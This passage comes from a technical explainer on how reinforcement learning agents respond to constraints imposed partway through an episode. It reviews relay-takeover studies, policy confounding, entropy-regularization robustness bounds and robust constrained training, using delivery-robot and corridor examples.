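| Steps until compliance | 4 | Never complies |
| Total cost after onset | 50 | 50 |
| Task return lost | 950 | 0 |
| Unavoidable violation | 50 | 1 |
| Avoidable violation | 0 | 49 |

The episode average is the same for both vans and does not show that van A was 20 km/h over the limit at onset, which could matter a great deal to a pedestrian. The peak does show this, but it makes van A look worse than van B, even though van A responded perfectly and van B did not respond at all.

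Averaging the runs before aligning them can hide the spike too. Suppose the limit for van A drops at a random step between 26 and 75. Averaged over many runs, the van's speed is about 1 km/h above the limit at most steps in that range. Aligning the same runs at the step where the limit drops shows an excess of 20, 15, 10 and 5 km/h on successive steps, then zero.

A real experiment with a learning agent shows the same effect on a longer timescale. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), the goal of a simulated pinball task moved after episode 250, and the agent kept training. Its success rate was 96.76% over the next 250 episodes but 52.0% over the first ten of them. Those ten are only 4% of the episodes, so they have little effect on the average. The experiment changed the goal between episodes rather than adding a constraint during one, so it illustrates the averaging problem but not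 the response to a constraint.

### Trained to comply, but not to recover

In ordinary training, the constraint applies from the first step of every episode. As the policy improves, the agent gathers less experience of breaking the constraint. A robot that trains with closures on its map from the start learns to turn into the side passage at the junction. By the end of training, it almost never drives toward closed floor at 2 m/s, as it would if the floor closed late.

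#### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how agents cope with unfamiliar states. They trained 160 agents, ten with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots. Each agent ran 200 episodes, and the researchers took five states from each of its best 100. In their relay evaluation, a different agent takes over from one of these states, partway through the episode, and fails if the robot falls before completing a set number of further steps. The test adds no constraint, the dynamics and the task stay the same, and the agent taking over receives its usual input with no notice of the takeover.

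The table gives average failure rates for two of the algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) uses entropy regularization and reuses old experience in training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains only on data from its recent policy. In each case, the states came from agents trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's |
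|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% | 38.0% | 3.91% | 81.6% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0.00% | 70.1% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Four-legged ant | 0.63% | 2.70% | 1.03% | 3.52% |

The agents that produced the states rarely fell when they continued from them. This provides a reference policy of the kind described above and shows that nearly all the extra failures were avoidable. Lan and colleagues watched the simulations and saw that each agent balanced in its own fixed posture and had to correct the posture it inherited before it could run. The four-legged robot is hard to tip over, which probably explains its low failure rates. Individual agents also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points for SAC on the humanoid.

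Lan and colleagues also found that SAC's estimate of future reward was lower in states where it went on to fail. On humanoid states taken from other SAC agents, the estimate averaged 103 before failures and 305 before successes. They then trained the agent by starting some episodes from its own past states, favoring those with low estimates. The failure rate on other SAC agents' humanoid states fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, and ordinary performance did not suffer. Starting from one other agent's states instead raised the failure rate to 55.7%, while using states from 16 other agents lowered it to 13.2%. Practice from the middle of an episode therefore helps only if the starting states are varied enough.

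These failure rates do not carry over directly to new constraints. When the floor closes in front of the delivery robot, the robot's position and speed are familiar because they come from its own policy, but their combination with a closure is unfamiliar. The robot may respond better than an agent that takes over in an unfamiliar posture, or it may not respond at all.

#### Ignoring information that used to be redundant

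An agent may not respond to a constraint at all because of a problem that Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call policy confounding. An agent's policy limits the situations it meets, and some inputs become redundant in those situations. The network can then learn to ignore an input that it would need elsewhere.

The main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It earns +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. After the start it observes only its location, although it can remember earlier observations. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, its location identifies the right goal, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

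The researchers then tested agents in a version of the maze with ice in the middle, which pushes an agent from one path to the other. The ice is there from the first step, but the agent meets it partway through, without warning. The ice changes the dynamics but not the goals. PPO agents could no longer choose the correct goal reliably. During training, their return in the icy maze first rose and then fell as they settled on their preferred paths, while their performance in the original maze stayed good.

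The same thing could happen if closures always began at step one. A trained robot would be in the side passage whenever the floor was closed and in the main corridor whenever it was open. Past the junction, it could choose the right action from its location alone, so the network could stop using the map. If the floor closed when the robot was at metre six, the announcement would appear in its input but might not change what the robot does.

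Another maze used by Suau and colleagues poses a similar problem, although they did not test constraints. The agent's input gives its column and row, and the path it learns in training stays in the top row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. PPO agents did poorly there, even though the input correctly gave the new row.

A second algorithm, DQN, which learns from a stored buffer of past experience, performed optimally in all three of the paper's mazes with and without the changes. DQN handled the ice when its buffer held the last 100,000 steps, but its performance fell when the buffer held only the last 10,000, because these contained little except the agent's recent behavior. Continuing to take random actions 10% of the time let DQN handle the ice even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze.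 Random actions were not enough in the third maze, where the agent must collect a key before it goes to a door.

These are all toy grids, and the researchers leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. But their results show that putting a constraint in the agent's input does not guarantee that the policy uses it. A test can check this by announcing the constraint in some runs, withholding it in others, and comparing the agent's behavior to see whether the announcement had any effect.

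### What published tests change, and when

Few published tests impose a new constraint in the middle of an episode. Three experiments come close in different respects.

#### A new danger zone between training epochs

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) added a constraint partway through training. Their agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, each described in a short sentence, and must avoid a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second zone appears, as if a fire had spread, but the movement rules stay the same. The agent then continues training with new examples of safe and unsafe routes, so it has many episodes to adapt.

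The researchers compared three agents: one learned the constraint from examples, one received a hand-coded constraint that was updated after the change, and one had no constraint. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten trials. Violations can exceed 1 because an agent can enter danger zones several times in an episode.

| Agent | Violations before | Violations after | Safe success after |
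|---|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | 0.833 ± 0.477 | 1.523 ± 0.665 | 0.231 ± 0.158 |
| Hand-coded constraint | 1.102 ± 0.601 | 1.860 ± 0.926 | 0.212 ± 0.137 |
| No constraint | 1.757 ± 1.117 | 2.588 ± 1.251 | 0.189 ± 0.077 |

The agent with the learned constraint had the fewest violations on average after the change. Its lead over the hand-coded constraint is 0.34, which could easily be chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 0.36 with ten independent trials each. Its lead over the agent with no constraint is clearer, at about 2.4 standard errors, but most of that lead existed before the second zone appeared. Violations rose by 0.69 with the learned constraint, 0.76 with the hand-coded one and 0.83 with none, so the new zone affected the three agents similarly.

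All three reached the goal safely in less than a quarter of episodes, which suggests that they had not mastered the basic task. A version built on a small language model had no violations before or after the change, but an agent that never moves would also have none, and this version reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes. The zones are at (2,2) and (3,3) in the paper's text but at (1,1) and (2,2) in a figure caption. Chua and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that an agent can keep learning after a constraint changes, but it does not measure how a policy responds once training has ended.

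#### New patients from the first step

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested finished policies but changed the dynamics instead of the constraint. Their simulator covers three forms of diabetes care and three age groups. An agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a single simulated patient, then tested them, without retraining, on nine new patients. Test episodes lasted seven simulated days, up from one in training.

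The agents were not told how a new patient's body differed, for example in sensitivity to insulin. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time in the target range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower with new patients than with the training patients. With a standard Lagrangian version of PPO, it fell from 85.3% to 75.2%. The researchers give two examples of safety requirements, more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The average results of all seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients and failed both on the new ones. The eighth algorithm kept patients in range only 37% of the time even in training.

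A safety filter that forecasts glucose and discourages risky recommendations recovered much of the loss in some groups. In the group with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised the Lagrangian agent's time in range by 14 points.

The testbed gives good evidence that an agent that satisfies a constraint in training may not satisfy it under different dynamics. But the patient's dynamics differ from those in training from the first step onward, and the target range never moves, so there is no onset or recovery to measure. Time in range is also averaged over the whole run, so it has the weakness shown in the van example. The simulator could support a closer test, such as narrowing the target range on day three and reporting glucose in the hours that follow.

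#### A jump partway through a laboratory run

Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Ultracold Atom Experiments*, tested a trained agent on a sudden change within an episode, using real equipment. Their apparatus cools rubidium atoms and traps them with lasers and a magnetic field. The agent adjusts the frequency of the cooling laser, using images of the light from the atoms. Each 1.5-second run has 25 steps of 60 milliseconds, and the reward at the end is higher for a larger and colder cloud of atoms.

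In training, the researchers added a hidden offset to the agent's frequency setting. It varied from run to run but stayed constant within each one. In the test, the offset jumped at step 15 by about 5 MHz, or 0.82 times the natural width of the atomic transition. The agent was not told about the jump and had never encountered one during a run. It corrected for the jump after one step, using a single image.

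The reward still fell, because the shifted laser had pushed atoms out of the trap before the agent could react. The agent gets one image every 60 milliseconds and no warning, so it could not have responded sooner. This looks like a small laboratory example of unavoidable loss. Reinschmidt and colleagues therefore caution against comparing these rewards directly with those from runs without a jump.

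Training probably explains much of the fast response. The agent had practised finding an unknown offset at the start of each run, and the jump required the same skill later in the run. Another agent, trained without offsets, ignored the images and replayed a memorized sequence when the researchers gave it a constant offset. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can apply a practised correction at an unfamiliar time. The dynamics always changed at the same step and by the same amount, so the experiment does not show how an agent would respond to a new rule or to a change at a random step.

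### Simulators with changes inside an episode

Researchers have few ready-made tools for such tests. *AbideGym* observes that most benchmarks test adaptation across episodes, not within them. For example, the formal model in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, allows changes only between episodes.

*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) offers one alternative, a grid world in which an agent must use a key to open a door. If the agent stays still for too long, the key stops working and a floor tile appears that opens the door instead. The simulator's state variables include a flag for this change, which alters how the environment works but does not forbid anything. Because inactivity triggers the change, an agent that keeps moving never encounters it, and agents that do encounter it have already run into difficulty. Longer inactivity enlarges the grid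 and returns the agent to the start, which erases the state it was in. Aryan and colleagues describe the design but report no results for trained agents.

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what the test requires. It builds on a widely used collection of simulated tasks and lets users schedule changes at fixed, periodic or random steps. Users also choose whether the agent is told nothing about a change, only that something changed, or also how large the change was. An agent that plans ahead can receive an up-to-date model of the environment.

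In one experiment, an agent balances a pole on a cart while the pole grows heavier after every decision. A planning method that simulates possible futures before each move scored 702.7 when it was notified of the change and given an updated model, and 149.0 when it was not notified. A learned policy that does not plan scored 100.8 with notification and 96.0 without, although it also received some extra training in the notified runs. In a task with slippery ice, the planner scored lower with notification (0.15) than without it (0.24). Notification is therefore most useful when the agent has some way to act on it, and even then the benefit varies by task.

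These experiments alter physical properties such as mass and friction, not constraints. Most tests with a single change make it right after the first decision, when the agent has hardly committed to a course of action. Scores cover the whole episode, so they have the same weakness as the vans' average. Keplinger and colleagues define a measure of regret that resembles avoidable violation, with reward in place of cost. It compares how the best policy for the old conditions and the best policy for the new ones perform under the new conditions. They note that the best new policy is usually unknown and provide simpler measures to use instead. To test a sudden constraint, a user would need to add a cost function that switches on at a scheduled step, record costs separately from reward, and save the state at onset.

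*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) changes constraints within an episode. Its method combines a learned policy with a safe controller. In the demonstration, a cart balancing a pole must reach a target while avoiding two moving objects. The physics stays the same, and the method adapts its safe region to the objects, so the constraints are in effect announced. The cart reached the target without a violation, but the objects move along the track instead of appearing without warning, so the controller has time to avoid them.

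## Preparing for a constraint that is not yet known

Driving more slowly helps a robot stop short of a sudden closure, but choosing the right speed requires an estimate of how often closures happen and how far ahead of the robot they appear. Designers often don't have that estimate. Some training methods aim to make an agent less vulnerable without it, either by rewarding varied behavior or by training the agent against an adversary that makes its environment harder.

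Researchers have mostly tested these methods with new obstacles, altered physics and altered rewards. These changes resemble a new constraint, but a rule against crossing part of a floor does not physically stop a robot as a wall would, so a robot that does not know about the rule can drive across.

### A bonus for varied actions

The *entropy* of a policy in a state measures how unpredictable its next action is:

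$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln n$ if it chooses equally among $n$ actions. Policy-entropy regularization adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Bigr].$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much reward the agent receives per unit of entropy. Soft Actor-Critic, one of the algorithms in the relay tests, trains with this bonus. Without it, some deterministic policy is always optimal in an ordinary Markov decision process, so maximizing reward does not require the agent to keep using a second route.

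In the corridor with the spill, the straight route returns 8 and the side passage 5. If the junction is the only real choice and there is no cost limit, the best regularized policy takes the side passage with probability $1/(1+e^{3/\alpha})$, which is about 5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 35% at $\alpha = 5$. This variety lowers the robot's average return, to 6.9 at $\alpha = 5$, even if nothing ever changes.

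#### A bound on the worst case

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, asked what this variety buys. They imagine an adversary that looks at the policy and then changes the dynamics to reduce the return as much as it can, within a budget $\varepsilon$. Entropy-regularized training maximizes a lower bound on the return that survives, provided that it uses a different, "pessimistic" reward:

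$$\bar r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the original reward $r$ must be positive. The logarithm gives low rewards more weight. For example, a reward that alternates between 1 and 9 has a higher average than a steady reward of 4 (5 versus 4), but a lower average logarithm (1.10 versus 1.39). The second term favors places where outcomes are already random, which makes the policy harder to exploit. If the randomness is the same everywhere, designers can ignore this term. Otherwise they need a model of the dynamics to compute it.

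With $\tilde p$ for the adversary's dynamics, the bound is

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \ \ge\ \exp\bigl(J_1(\pi;\bar r) + \ln T - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $J_1(\pi;\bar r)$ is the regularized objective with $\alpha = 1$, the pessimistic reward and the original dynamics. The published inequality lacks the $-\varepsilon$. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remark that earlier formulations neglected either the budget or the coefficient, and a tiny example confirms that the term is necessary. Suppose an episode has one step and one state, and the agent chooses equally among four actions that each earn 1. Its return is 1 whatever happens, but without the $-\varepsilon$ the "lower bound" would be 4. Under the paper's measure, even unchanged dynamics use $\ln 4$ of the budget,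 and subtracting that gives exactly 1. For a fixed budget the correction does not alter which policy is best, so the main idea holds: each extra unit of entropy offsets one unit of the adversary's budget.

How the paper measures the budget also limits what the theorem covers. The measure uses the ratio of each transition's old probability to its new one at every state the agent visits. If a transition that used to happen becomes impossible, as when a solid wall blocks the agent's path, the ratio is infinite and no finite budget allows the change.

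#### Obstacles and a mid-episode push

Eysenbach and Levine nonetheless tested the entropy bonus against a wall, and it helped. They trained two policies to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, one with $\alpha = 0.01$ and the other with almost no bonus, $\alpha = 0.00001$. For the test, they placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal. The blocks changed the dynamics from the first step, and no signal indicated their presence. The policy with almost no bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the blocks. The regularized policy used many routes, and the puck often got past.

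Adding noise to an ordinary policy is not equivalent to training a regularized one. In a second test, an agent had to cross a plane with costly regions that it knew from training. An unannounced L-shaped obstacle stood on the later part of its route from the start of the episode. Eysenbach and Levine's regularized agent moved predictably near the costly regions and varied its path afterward, so it often avoided the obstacle. An ordinary agent with random noise added to its actions could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly regions on the way.

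In the pushing task, the researchers also moved the puck a set distance in a random direction at step 20 of a 151-step episode. All the policies did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger displacements. The agent had no warning, but it could observe the puck's new position. The disturbance put the agent in an unfamiliar state without changing the rules or the later dynamics, so this test is more like the relay tests than a floor closure.

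### A bonus for visiting varied places

A robot can vary its actions without varying where it goes. For example, a robot that weaves from side to side in one corridor earns an action bonus at every step, but a single closure still blocks its way. A robot that chooses between two corridors at random and then drives straight earns the bonus only once, at the junction, even though its route varies.

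State-entropy regularization rewards the second kind of variety. Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps counting less because of discounting. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi,\pi}[r] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\mu_\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\mu_\pi) = -\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\ln\mu_\pi(s).$$

For changes in the reward, Ashlag and colleagues prove an exact equality, where Eysenbach and Levine's result for dynamics is only a bound. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the amount by which an adversary reduces the average reward in state $s$, and let $S$ be the number of states. If the adversary has to satisfy

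$$\alpha \ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}\Bigr) \le \varepsilon,$$

then the agent's worst-case reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi,\pi}[r] + \alpha\bigl(\mathcal{H}(\mu_\pi) - \ln S\bigr) - \varepsilon.$$

The term in brackets is zero when the agent divides its time equally among all states and negative otherwise. For example, with two states, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, if the agent spends 90% of its time in one state, the adversary's best move is to cut the reward there by 0.59 and raise it by 1.61 in the other. This lowers the agent's average reward by 0.37. If the agent divides its time equally, the adversary cannot lower its average reward.

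The coefficient $\alpha$ also determines how concentrated the damage can be. With four states, $\varepsilon = 1$, and an adversary that changes only one state, the largest possible cut is about 1 when $\alpha$ is close to zero, 2.06 at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.17 at $\alpha = 5$, and it approaches 4 as $\alpha$ grows. A similar theorem holds for policy entropy, but there the adversary targets the agent's most common actions in each state instead of its most visited states.

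If designers represent a newly closed stretch of floor as a penalty in the reward, the closure is a concentrated change of this kind. The theorem is therefore relevant to unknown constraints, but it guarantees only the total reward. An agent can collect enough reward elsewhere to meet the guarantee and still cross the closed floor in every episode. The theorem also compares whole episodes under different reward functions, so it does not cover a penalty that begins partway through an episode.

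#### A blocked grid and a blocked puck

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty 8 × 8 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. An agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned 1 for reaching the goal. One group had no entropy bonus, one had a policy-entropy bonus, and one had both bonuses. The researchers chose the largest coefficients that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. They then made three changes, all from the first step:

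| Change in the test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A six-cell wall in a random column | Dynamics | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven scattered wall cells | Dynamics | Both bonuses helped, policy entropy slightly more |
| The goal in a random cell | Reward | Both bonuses helped, state entropy more |

Each comparison used 25 training runs per method and 200 test episodes per run. The agents had trained only on the empty grid, so they had no practice responding to a wall, even if one came into view.

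The team also repeated the puck test with three 3 cm blocks on the usual path, again in place from the first step. A trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 0.1 of the goal, and state entropy gave substantially more successes. Raising the coefficient increased the success rate until it levelled off.

Policy entropy alone did poorly against the blocks, although it had often been enough in Eysenbach and Levine's version of the task. The two studies differed in their training algorithms, their methods for choosing coefficients and the positions of the blocks. Such details evidently determine how much policy entropy helps against an obstacle.

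The state-entropy agents also received a policy-entropy bonus, which kept training stable, so the first results did not separate the two effects. The researchers then trained one of these policies for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its actions became much less random, but it handled the blocks about as well as before. The agents' ability to handle the blocks therefore seems to come mostly from visiting varied places.

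State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy. With $n$ recorded runs, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ for policy entropy, but to $n^{-1/D}$ for state entropy in $D$ dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as many runs for policy entropy, but 16 times as many for state entropy in four dimensions. If designers estimate state entropy from a single run, the bonus can even be counterproductive, because an agent can visit the most states by always taking the longest route. In the puck task, state entropy lost its clear advantage over policy entropy when it was estimated from four runs. Performance without the blocks hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

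### What an entropy bonus cannot guarantee

Ashlag and colleagues also derive a lower bound for changes in dynamics. It again uses a ratio, here between the time spent in each state before and after the change, so it does not apply when a new wall makes a previously visited state unreachable.

An exact result like the one for rewards is impossible. Let $J(\pi,P)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The researchers prove that no regularizer $\Omega(\pi,P)$, other than zero, can satisfy

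$$\min_{\tilde P} J(\pi,\tilde P) = J(\pi,P) + \Omega(\pi,P)$$

for every reward function, however one chooses the set of possible dynamics $\tilde P$. The proof is short. Suppose every state and action earns the same reward. No change in dynamics can then affect the return, so $\Omega$ has to be zero for every policy. Since $\Omega$ does not depend on the reward, it has to be zero for every other reward function too. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy and the dynamics, so it cannot solve worst-case problems over dynamics in general. It can still provide a lower bound, and it can still help in practice, as it did with the blocks.

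An entropy bonus can also make rare bad outcomes more common. Suppose one action always returns 10, while another returns 19.99 with probability 90% and −80 with probability 10%, averaging 9.99. Without a bonus, the agent takes the certain 10. With $\alpha = 1$, it chooses the two about equally often because their averages are almost the same, and about 5% of episodes end at −80. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large for any positive coefficient. An engineer who cares about the worst few deliveries cannot assume that more entropy improves them.

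### Keeping away from known constraints

Policy entropy also affects agents that already have constraints to obey. To stay within the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can keep complying, an agent must avoid every action that leads out of it. Its policy's entropy is therefore at most $\ln n$ in a state with $n$ viable actions. Massiani and colleagues use this bound to explain why entropy-regularized agents keep their distance from constraints.

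One example is a grid with four possible moves and a cliff along part of the bottom row. A fence along the cliff removes the move over the edge. In a cell beside the fence, the agent has three permitted moves, so its policy's entropy is at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Elsewhere the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The maximum entropy bonus per step is therefore about $0.29\alpha$ lower beside the fence.

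Suppose the shortest path runs past three fenced cells, and a path one row further away takes one extra step, with a penalty of 1. The longer path avoids losing up to $3 \times 0.29\alpha = 0.86\alpha$ of bonus, so it is worthwhile when $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.16. This threshold is rough because an agent on its way to a goal does not choose equally among all its moves. The effect also extends to cells two away from the cliff, where all four moves are permitted but the agent makes one of them less often because it leads to a cell with less bonus.

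In the grid, agents with a higher $\alpha$ took a longer path, farther from the cliff. Massiani and colleagues then trained agents to balance a pendulum, with a reward for leaning it toward 40° and a penalty for letting it pass 90°. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°. Agents with a higher $\alpha$ kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood more noise in their actions. This noise was absent in training but present throughout each test episode, and the agents were not told about it. The forbidden angles stayed the same.

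Greater caution also slowed a one-legged hopping robot as $\alpha$ rose, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected only the reward for not falling. Designers have to raise the penalty for violations along with $\alpha$, because a large enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

In these tests, each agent always took its policy's most likely action (the *mode*), so the protection came from where the agent positioned itself. In Eysenbach and Levine's test with the blocks, the protection came from random choices during the test. Engineers who switch off a policy's randomness before deployment may therefore keep the agent's distance from known constraints but lose its variety of routes.

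#### Does the distance help with unknown constraints?

The argument covers only actions that known constraints rule out. On open floor, a robot at 2 m/s has as many permitted actions as a robot at 1 m/s, so the bonus does not reward slowing down. When the floor ahead closes, the number of viable actions falls, but by then training is over and the policy no longer adjusts to the drop.

Distance from a known hazard does help if the new constraint extends an old one. If a cell at the edge of the cliff crumbles, an agent that walks one row further back is still on safe ground. A robot that stays well away from a puddle has some protection if the puddle spreads. But an agent that has moved away from a hazard on the left may be closer to one that appears on the right. In the grid, an agent with only the entropy bonus heads for the top corners, which are the worst places to be if the top row closes.

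Massiani and colleagues did not test new constraints, but their formula suggests that the benefit extends only to those that appear near old ones.

### Two equal routes and one blockage

A small example shows what variety alone can achieve. Suppose two equally long corridors lead to the ward, and an obstruction blocks one of them in every delivery. The robot has no information about which one is blocked, and it cannot turn back.

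| Situation | Always goes left | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Left corridor blocked before the fork | Fails 100% | Fails 50% |
| Right corridor blocked before the fork | Fails 0% | Fails 50% |
| Worst of these two cases | Fails 100% | Fails 50% |
| Average, if both are equally likely | Fails 50% | Fails 50% |
| Robot's own corridor blocked after the fork | Fails 100% | Fails 100% |

If the robot goes left with probability $q$ and the blockage is on the left with probability $b$, its chance of failure is

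$$qb + (1-q)(1-b).$$

When $b$ is one half, this equals one half for every $q$. Mixing therefore protects against an adversary that knows the robot's habits, but it does not reduce the average number of failures from a random blockage. If the left corridor is blocked 70% of the time, a robot that mixes equally fails in 50% of deliveries, compared with 30% for a robot that always goes right.

Mixing does not help in the last row, because the robot chooses a corridor at random at metre three and is already committed when that corridor closes at metre six.

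The tests with blocks look more favorable partly because the researchers put the blocks on the route that an ordinary agent usually takes, which is close to that agent's worst case. A fairer test of average performance would place the blocks randomly, as the grid test did with its wall.

Being able to retry probably helps in the grid too, since an agent that bumps into a wall can try another direction. In the two-corridor example, suppose a robot that meets the blockage can return to the fork. If it chooses a corridor at random each time, it will still not have found the open one after three attempts in only 12.5% of deliveries, compared with half of deliveries for a robot that always chooses left.

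The robot gets no such second chance when the constraint is a rule it cannot see. It drives across the closed floor without bumping into anything and reaches the ward. It has broken the rule, and nothing prompted it to try the other corridor. Success against obstacles can therefore overstate how well varied behavior protects against an unannounced constraint.

### Training against the worst case

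Designers can also build the adversary into training instead of relying on a bonus. *Robust* reinforcement learning trains for the worst dynamics in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a constraint that has to hold for every member of the set. In terms of cost, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi,P) \le d.$$

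The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the possible dynamics. The cost function and the limit $d$ stay the same throughout. One of the paper's examples is a drone whose battery runs out because real conditions differ from the simulator. The drone is required not to run out in either case, but the conditions affect how easily it can meet that requirement.

The problem is harder than ordinary constrained training because the dynamics that reduce the reward most may not be the ones that raise the cost most. For example, a robot may be delayed by a slow floor but slide into a forbidden area on a slippery one. The two worst cases cannot be combined into the single score that Lagrangian training normally uses, and the usual proof that the multiplier method finds the best policy no longer applies. Wang and colleagues instead prove that their algorithm reaches a stationary point, where further small updates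 bring no improvement. Under an additional condition, the policy at that point violates the constraint by at most a small tolerance.

The experiments use a set in which, at every step, the normal dynamics apply with probability $1-\delta$ and anything can happen with probability $\delta$. They test $\delta$ values of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.2, a robot would complete a 12-step corridor without a disturbance only 7% of the time. The tasks were a frozen lake, a taxi task and randomly generated problems. Disturbances were possible from the first step and were not announced. An ordinary constrained method earned more reward than the robust one but violated the constraint in the worst case. An agent that prepares for disturbances this frequent gives up reward even if none occur.

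#### An adversary that learns gradually

An adversary at full strength from the start can prevent an agent from learning its task. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) trains the adversary alongside the agent. The adversary is a neural network that sets the probabilities of the next state. It starts from the estimated dynamics and gradually makes them worse for the agent's combined score of reward and cost, while a penalty keeps them near a set distance from the estimate.

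That distance depends on how much data the designers have. In a grid with 25 cells and four moves, at the 90% confidence that Bossens uses, the formula excludes nothing when the data contain fewer than 13 examples of a given move from a given cell, so the adversary can send the agent anywhere. The set therefore represents ignorance about what an action does. More data can shrink it, but the designers could not use data about the old dynamics to predict which corridor the hospital will close next.

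Bossens tested the policies in two 5 × 5 grids where some cells incur a cost. The tests varied the probability that a move succeeds. Each change applied from the first step without the agent being told, and the cells that incur a cost stayed in place. The score is the return minus 500 for each unit of cost above the limit, so higher is better.

| Training method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −9,443.7 | −512.4 |
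| Constraint, estimated dynamics | −133.6 | −259.1 |
| Constraint, worst dynamics for cost | −200.0 | −30.6 |
| Constraint, gradual adversary | −76.7 | −48.1 |

In the first grid, the agent trained on the worst dynamics for cost satisfied the constraint but never found the goal. It scored −200 in every run because an episode lasts 200 steps, and it did worse than an agent with no protection against changed dynamics. In the second grid, where costs were harder to avoid and the data allowed a smaller uncertainty set, the same method performed best. The unprotected constrained agent's results varied widely in that grid (±218.3), so it is uncertain how far behind it was. The gradual adversary did well in both grids, but neither test introduced a new forbidden cell.

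#### An adversary with limited speed

Many robust methods let the adversary choose new dynamics at every step, regardless of what it chose before. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, give the example of a pendulum whose mass and length could change completely from one moment to the next. An agent that prepares for this becomes too cautious, because real pendulums do not behave that way. The researchers instead describe the dynamics by a set of parameters $\psi$, such as mass and length, and limit how fast they can change:

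$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L.$$

Zouitine and colleagues trained three versions of the agent: one receives the current parameters, one receives its previous state and action to help it infer them, and one receives only the current state. The convergence proof applies to the version that knows the parameters. When the agent doesn't know them, there may be no single best policy that depends on the current state alone. In simulated robot tasks where the dynamics changed gradually during the episode, they report better results than earlier robust methods, and their agents remained robust on standard tests.

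The speed limit makes the adversary more realistic for wear, weather and traffic, but less useful for sudden events. Suppose a robot's braking rate can change by at most 0.05 m/s² per step. A drop from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s² then takes ten steps, so the agent can slow down as the floor gets worse. If a spill causes the same drop in a single step, the agent is unprepared. An adversary without a speed limit prepares the agent for the spill, but also makes it more cautious when the floor is dry.

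#### An adversary that chooses the rule

In all three worst-case methods, the adversary changes the dynamics. To cover unknown constraints, designers could let it choose the cost function too. With $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of constraints that might take effect, the requirement becomes

$$J_{c'}(\pi) \le d \quad\text{for every } c' \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If the robot cannot tell which constraint is in force, it has to satisfy every possible constraint with the same behavior. In the two-corridor example, one possible rule forbids the left corridor and the other forbids the right. If the hospital permits no violations, the robot can comply only by staying in the pharmacy. If the hospital permits a violation in half of all deliveries, a robot that chooses a corridor at random complies with both rules. But a robot that can see which corridor is closed before it reaches the fork can take the other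 one, with no violations and no loss of return.

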